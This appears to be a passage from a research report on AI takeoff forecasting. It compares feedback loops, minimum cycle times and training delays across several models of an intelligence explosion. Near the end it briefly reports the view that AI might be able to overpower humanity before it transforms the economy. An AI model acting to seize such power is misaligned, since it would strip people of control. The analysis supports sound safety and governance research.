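In the equivalent continuous equation, capability reaches infinity after three months. In the version with cycles, capability grows extremely fast but is finite on every date, because only a finite number of cycles have finished by then and each added a finite amount.

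The last column shows why doubling time can mislead. Doubling time combines the length of a cycle with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time / number of doublings per cycle

In the example, doubling time falls towards zero because the gains get larger, while generation time stays at three months. A forecaster who saw only the falling doubling time might wrongly conclude that a singularity was coming.

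Ord proves that a process made up of cycles has a singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, however many cycles there are.
2. The gains add up without limit.

The first condition is hard to meet, because cycles can keep getting shorter without their total time being finite. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit, so there is no singularity, even if every gain is vastly larger than the last. If the cycles instead take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, the total is only about 1.6 years, and adding a single point of capability per cycle would be enough for a singularity.

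### Solomonoff's example, with a minimum cycle

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process in 1985 that meets both conditions. As Ord retells it, AI takes over the research that keeps computers getting faster. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

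2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Computing speed would therefore become infinite after four years. The example leaves out several obstacles that Ord points to, including ideas getting harder to find and chip factories getting more expensive.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because people or robots still have to make the new chips. The first four doublings take as long as before, and every later one takes three months:

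| Years | Computing speed with no minimum | Computing speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |
| 6 | – | 8,192 times |

Growth settles at four doublings, or 16-fold, a year. The two versions are identical for the first three and three-quarter years, so nobody could use data on computing speed to tell them apart before then.

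The pace is steady because each cycle brings exactly one doubling. If each three-month cycle brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would keep accelerating, as in the example with squares, but it would never become infinite.

A fixed delay has the same effect in a continuous model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modify the innovation equation that Chan and colleagues use, so that AI's research effort depends on how good the software was some time ago:

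dA/dt = constant × A(now)^(1−β) × A(D months ago)^λ

In an illustrative example, returns to research are about 1.39 and the initial doubling time is about 4.5 months. Without a delay, the software level A becomes infinite in less than 17 months, but any fixed delay prevents this, however high the returns are. If the delay is three months, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved by ten doublings would reach 20 after 6.4 months, and 40 after 6.4 more.

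Li and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements also take effect immediately. This gap matters because a company can improve the tools around a model within days. Ord acknowledges that some loops take only seconds, but expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Whether AI development has a minimum generation time therefore remains a matter of judgement, although Ord's theorem shows what would follow if it does.

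### How AI could shorten the waits

Training time is the easiest delay to shorten, because a company can use part of any gain in efficiency to finish sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the next run can take a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. According to Eth and Davidson's analysis for Forethought, if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long.

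Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent one. They don't expect training runs to keep getting shorter forever, and Ord thinks the runs would eventually reach a minimum length. But they might keep getting shorter for long enough to allow a great deal of progress first.

The size of the delay depends on how suddenly AI takes over research. Davidson and Houlden's variant with training time, which barely changed their results, assumes that companies shorten training gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also considers a more abrupt case. Full automation arrives while training runs are still long, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the computing power goes to research and half to further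 training of the AI. A simple spreadsheet model then gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | No training time | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Training time roughly doubles or triples the length of the explosion, a much larger effect than in the gradual case. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins. In the model, training is continuous and has no minimum cycle length, so the infinite endpoint is only a convenient way to compare scenarios.

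Companies could also avoid some training runs by improving existing models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could introduce and test some of these improvements within a day. They cite an Epoch estimate that selected techniques each improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 30. Each technique is therefore equivalent to only about two to five doublings of computation, so sustaining an explosion would require many more of them.

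Training data could also slow the cycle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* explains that developers now get much of their best data from human experts and human-built software, but AI that surpassed people would have to produce better data from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce higher-quality data than people can.

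AI might also find faster ways to make chips and build factories, as in the rapid scenario of the three-loop analysis, but this work is harder to speed up than training because it depends on materials, equipment and physical tests. A company can also shorten training by choosing a smaller model, while a half-built factory can't produce useful chips.

### Which models include the waits

Modellers deal with these waits in several ways:

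| Treatment of time | Models |
|---|---|
| Gains feed back immediately | Eth and Davidson's model, Davidson and Houlden's main version, the AI Futures Model, METR's model, the 2026 network model and Cunningham and colleagues' conditions |
| Rapid expansion costs more, but there is no separate delay | GATE |
| An optional delay for chips | The compute-centric framework |
| An allowance for training time | Davidson and Houlden's variant and the spreadsheet model |
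| Estimated waits, but no simulation | The three-loop analysis |
| An explicit delay in the equations | Li and colleagues' delayed model and Burtsev's model, described below |

In Cunningham and colleagues' conditions, a loop that takes a day counts as much as an equally strong one that takes ten years. Ignoring the delays is reasonable for finding out whether progress can sustain its own acceleration, but it makes the conditions of little use for estimating how soon the acceleration would become noticeable.

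In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the strength of AI's feedback on research with the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, the benefit of a small advance grows from one development cycle to the next. The length of the cycle doesn't affect this threshold, but it limits the speed of growth.

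If the ratio is 2, the extra progress from an unexpected breakthrough can at most double with each cycle, however many researchers and chips the company adds. Over a year, that extra progress could grow up to 16-fold with three-month cycles and up to 4,096-fold with one-month cycles. A company that already does a great deal of research would therefore gain more from shortening its cycle than from adding researchers. Burtsev also shows that a process just above the threshold can at first look like ordinary progress.

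### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to accelerate at first, as AI shortens each cycle by taking over work that people do slowly. Once the cycles are about as short as they can be, he expects progress to continue at a very fast, roughly constant percentage rate, then slow as the technology approaches its limits.

Even the steady phase could be much faster than past progress in computing. In Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum, computing speed grows 16-fold a year. At the 1.35-fold yearly growth that Epoch found for computation per dollar, a 16-fold improvement would take about nine years.

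Progress can be dangerous without accelerating. Ord considers a case where AI makes research ten times as fast but doesn't change the shape of the progress curve. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning.

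## How including a loop changes the length of takeoff

Estimates of how long takeoff will last run from months to decades. The models behind them contain different feedback loops, but they also time different events. In this table, any loop missing from the second column is absent from the model:

| Model | Loops computed | Chip supply | Delays | Clock starts and stops | Reported length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
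| Compute-centric framework, 2023 | Software, chip technology, economic | Computed | Optional, for chips | From AI that can take over 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | Median of 2.9 years |
| GATE, 2025 | Economic; research responds only to budgets | Computed | Fast expansion costs more | From the start of the simulation to enough computation to automate most tasks | Within two decades |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Software | Fixed | Training time, in one variant | The fastest year after AI takes over all AI research | About 60% chance of more than three years' progress in that year |
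| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Software | Set in advance | None | From an Automated Coder to superintelligence | 43% chance of less than three years |
| Network model, 2026 | Software, chip technology, economic | Computed | None | From a sudden rise in automation to infinite output | Within six years |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Software | Fixed | None | From full automation of AI research to progress ten times as fast | About 17 months |

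The 2025 three-loop analysis is missing because it describes scenarios and doesn't calculate a duration.

*GATE* reports that even with modest returns to research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. That is closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate. The economic gains in GATE arrive over roughly a decade. The network model's figure comes from a single simulation, in which AI suddenly does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector.

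### Why the durations can't be compared directly

The 2023 model's measure of takeoff ends when AI can take over every cognitive task, which is about where the software-only models' measure begins. Both models could therefore be right if takeoff lasted three years by the first measure and then another 17 months by the second.

In Open Philanthropy's framework, Davidson expected AI to go from full automation to superintelligence in less than a year. He estimated that software was already doubling about once a year and that full automation would increase the labour in software research more than tenfold. The next doubling would then take a month or less.

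Even within one set of simulations, the answer depends on where the clock starts and what the modeller assumes about the distance. The 2023 framework gives these results, in years:

| What the clock measures | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in software and chip research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
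| Whole economy, if full automation requires much less training | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Whole economy, Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

Takeoff looks slower in research than in the whole economy because research is probably easier for AI to automate, so the measured period starts earlier, when progress is still slow. In the third row, the median training requirement is about 10^31 operations instead of about 10^36. In the last row, Davidson widened the range to allow for sudden jumps in ability, which would shorten takeoff, and for practical delays, which would lengthen it.

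"20% of tasks" also means different things in different models. GATE counts all the economy's tasks, including physical ones. In the 2023 framework, going from 20% to 100% takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute. GATE adds about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training, so the same step takes about 200,000 times as much. *GATE* identifies the size of this increase as the main influence on how fast automation happens, so a user could make GATE's takeoff much shorter by reducing it, without changing any of the model's loops.

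Some of the figures are medians over thousands of runs, and others come from a single run. With Davidson's best guess for every setting, takeoff in the 2023 framework lasts about five years. The median over all runs is shorter for two reasons. First, the simulation rejects combinations of settings that imply AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which reduces the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. Second, in some runs research is easier to automate than other work.

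A fairer comparison uses the same distance for each model. Suppose the target is a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute:

- The 2023 framework takes about five years with its best-guess settings.
- Chan and colleagues' equation takes about a year and a half. Software doubles in 4.5 months at first, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.
- Davidson and Houlden's median settings imply about one year. They estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so the target is four years of ordinary progress. They also credit software with half of that progress, so making software research eight times as fast makes overall progress about four times as fast.

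The 2023 framework includes more loops than the other two models but has the longest takeoff, because it starts with AI that can do only a fifth of cognitive tasks, while the software-only models start with AI that does all the research. Comparing the published takeoff lengths is therefore a poor way to measure how much a loop changes the length of takeoff.

### An illustration with one target

Isolating the effect of a loop requires keeping everything else the same. The figures in this part are illustrations, not forecasts. Each is the time effective compute takes to rise 10,000-fold from the same starting point.

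Without feedback, if software becomes three times as efficient every year and the number of chips never changes, reaching the target takes 8.4 years. If the number of chips also grows 3.3-fold a year, effective compute grows almost tenfold a year, and reaching the target takes 4.0 years. That chip growth rate matches the doubling every seven months that Davidson and colleagues report for the world's AI computing power since 2022. This isn't a chip feedback loop, because the growth rate is an input that better AI can't change.

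Next, let AI do all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. The first doubling takes 7.6 months, which is the same speed as tripling in a year. By the growth equation in Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. That is 71% as long if r is 2, 89% if r is 1.2 and 119% if r is 0.8. A 10,000-fold rise requires about 13.3 doublings.

In the last set of cases, AI does the research and the number of chips also grows 3.3-fold a year. The extra chips run more AI researchers, so the amount of new research is proportional to software efficiency times the number of chips.

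| How software improves | Time with fixed chips | Time if chips grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold every year, with no loop | 8.4 years | 4.0 years |
| AI does the research, r = 2 | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| AI does the research, r = 1.2 | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| AI does the research, r = 0.8 | 30 years | 2.4 years |

With fixed chips and an r of 2, the first three doublings of software efficiency take 7.6, 5.4 and 3.8 months. The early doublings take nearly all the time, and software would become infinitely efficient only eight days after reaching the target. Ord correctly objects that a loop with a minimum cycle time never reaches infinity, but this has little effect on the length of this takeoff. A minimum cycle time would have more effect if it slowed the doublings before the target.

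With an r of 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the thirteenth alone takes five years. This is much slower than the case with no loop, even though AI does all the research, because the steady tripling in that case requires an ever-growing research effort from outside the model. At these returns, software triples only if all the research ever done grows almost fourfold, so people and companies would have to keep adding research at that pace. Once AI does all the work on a fixed stock of chips, research effort grows only as fast as software does, which is too slow to sustain the tripling.

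The loop itself doesn't slow software progress. If human effort kept growing as before and AI's research were added to it, software would improve at least as fast as in the first row. The figure is 30 years because outside inputs stop growing and the loop is too weak to replace that growth.

A growing supply of chips speeds up takeoff in two ways, by raising effective compute directly and by running more AI researchers. This shortens takeoff by about a year if r is 2, three years if r is 1.2 and more than 27 years if r is 0.8. When r is 0.8, the supply of chips grows only about 17-fold before the target is reached, while software becomes about 600 times as efficient. An r below 1 therefore rules out a software explosion on a fixed supply of chips, but takeoff can still be very fast if the supply keeps growing.

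The illustration leaves out crowding among researchers and the shortage of chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden represent both with a number p, which has a median of 0.3, and their version of the formula is 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Using it with fixed chips narrows the range considerably:

| r | p = 1, as in the illustration | p = 0.3 | p = 0.3, with research eight times as fast from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
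| 2 | 2.1 years | 4.8 years | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 4.5 years | 6.8 years | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 30 years | 12 years | 18 months |

The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's median for the initial jump in speed when AI takes over. With that jump, even a weak loop reaches the target within 18 months. Whether r is above or below 1 still determines whether progress accelerates, but the size of the jump has a larger effect on the time taken to reach this target.

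### Published runs with weaker loops or none

The clearest published test comes from the 2023 framework. Davidson first estimated how long it would take to cross the 10,000-fold gap if companies never used AI for research or production and relied only on growing human investment. A simple calculation gave about eight years, and the full simulation, which includes more bottlenecks, gave about 12. Letting AI contribute to software research, chip research and the economy reduced the simulation's estimate to about five years.

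That comparison removes AI's help in all three areas at once, so it can't show how much each loop contributed. In the same simulations, software efficiency and computation per dollar were improving at about the same rate two years before full automation, so software and hardware research were probably adding similar amounts to effective compute. The economic loop was slower, with world output taking twice as long to double.

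Davidson also moved each setting from its cautious value to its aggressive one and ranked the effects on takeoff. The training requirement and the size of the gap ranked highest, followed by the penalty for crowding among researchers and then the returns to software research. The returns to chip research aren't among the seven settings listed. The chip technology loop may still matter, because a setting's rank depends on how wide a range the modeller gives it, and Davidson was much less certain about software than about chips.

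A takeoff can also be short with hardly any feedback. Each year in the early part of the simulation, companies can triple the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run. If the gap is only 100-fold, human investment alone crosses it in two to three years, and much of that progress comes from moving existing chips into one training run. According to Open Philanthropy, the runs in which takeoff lasts less than a year mostly combine a small gap with plenty of room to increase that share. In some of them, AI has also automated much research before takeoff begins.

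Partial automation changes the date of full automation as well as the length of takeoff. Davidson estimates that help from weaker AI makes full automation arrive about six years earlier than in a previous forecast that ignored this help.

Davidson and Houlden varied the software loop rather than removing it. The table gives the chance of a given amount of progress in one year or in four months. For scale, three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

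| Version | Three years' progress in one year | Ten years' in one year | Three years' in four months | Ten years' in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With training time | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Gradual automation and growing computing power | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Computing power grows for five years in the gradual version, but the results don't show what more chips alone would add, because Davidson and Houlden also raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the ceiling on software three orders of magnitude further away. They made these two changes because this version starts earlier, before researchers have used up as many easy improvements, and they think the changes probably explain the more dramatic results.

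Their estimate of r gives a better idea of how much a fixed chip supply weakens the software loop. They start from data on image recognition, allow for more capable AI and for improvements made after initial training, and get an r of about 4. They then reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on larger amounts of hardware. A final reduction, to 1.2, allows for progress made before full automation. The two reductions for fixed chips are rough, but together they more than halve r. The illustration kept r the same in both columns, so it may understate how much a growing chip supply matters.

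The 17-month result from Chan and colleagues does not include such a reduction. They average estimates of r for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, and acknowledge that growth in computing power may have inflated these estimates. In two of the three fields, the 90% range extends below 1, and with r below 1, progress in their model would never become ten times as fast.

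Lifland corrected the AI Futures Model's forecasts, using judgement rather than simulation, to account for the chip and economic loops it leaves out and for companies moving to research that requires less computation. The corrections raise the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder by 17 percentage points, but raise the chance of reaching it within one year by only four points, from 26% to 30%. The smaller one-year increase fits the long waits for chips and factories, which leave the slower loops little time to help.

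In the network model, a loop can determine whether takeoff happens at all. If AI does only half of software research instead of all of it, growth settles at a steady rate, so there is no takeoff duration to compare with the six years in the first table.

The paper's condition also lets us remove only the chip technology loop. In the six-year case, the loops' strengths add up to 1.33. If AI does none of the hardware research, the total falls to about 1.08. This is still above the threshold of 1, but so close that growth might take many decades to become noticeable. Automating just 5% of hardware research could therefore make a difference of decades, although this depends on the uncertain estimate that returns to hardware research are about 5.

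The best evidence on the economic loop comes from GATE. Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles to the model: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who can't move to new tasks. The first two weaken the loop by reducing investment, while the third worsens bottlenecks in production.

| | Default settings | With all three obstacles |
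|---|---|---|
| Economic growth when AI can do 30% of tasks | More than 20% a year | – |
| Economic growth when AI can do 40% of tasks | – | 12% a year |
| When growth passes 30% a year | When AI can do about 50–70% of tasks | Around full automation |

Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little the obstacles slowed growth. But these results relate growth to the share of tasks AI can do, not to time. Lower investment also delays the point at which AI can do 40% of tasks, so the obstacles could lengthen takeoff by more than the table suggests.

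### When the slower loops matter

The chip and economic loops do little to shorten takeoff if software reaches the target before they take effect. In the illustration, the chip supply stays fixed for three years while companies design new chips and build factories, then grows 3.3-fold a year. If r is 2, software reaches the target in 2.1 years, before the chip supply starts to grow. If r is 1.2, the extra chips shorten takeoff from 4.5 years to 3.8, and if r is 0.8, they shorten it from 30 years to 5.2.

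A modeller who expects a strong software loop can therefore leave out the other loops and still get roughly the right duration, at least for a target of this size. If the software loop is weak, leaving them out would be a serious mistake, because the model would lack the loops that could compensate. This makes the slowest results of a software-only model its least reliable.

A low ceiling on software has a similar effect, even if r is high. If software could become only 100 times as efficient, no amount of research on fixed chips would reach the 10,000-fold target. Chips would have to supply the other factor of 100, which would take 3.9 years at 3.3-fold growth a year. Davidson and Houlden's estimated ceiling is well above this target, but it is mostly guesswork.

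Software progress could also stall well short of its ceiling. In the three-loop analysis's bumpy scenario, a software explosion raises effective compute about 1,000-fold and then fades. A further tenfold increase from chips alone would take almost two years at the recent rate of growth, or less if AI had sped up chip research and construction by then. Takeoff models that hold chips fixed would show the software explosion fading but not this later growth.

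The slower loops matter most if takeoff means a change in physical output. Software-only models don't include output, so an intelligence explosion in such a model could finish before the economy had grown at all. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour could raise world output sixfold, or fewer than three doublings, without more machines and buildings. Further growth would require factories, equipment and energy, so it would depend on the economic and chip production loops, or similar loops in other industries.

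Companies and governments may also be slow to use AI that already exists. Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capability from a takeoff in impact, which he generally expects to take longer. He considers it plausible that AI could be able to overpower humanity before it adds $10 trillion a year to world output. Takeoff would then have a negative length if measured from the economic milestone to the dangerous one.

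Takeoff can also be measured by the pace of technology in general, which depends less on any of these loops. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once it can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even if there is no software loop, computing power soon stops growing, and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.
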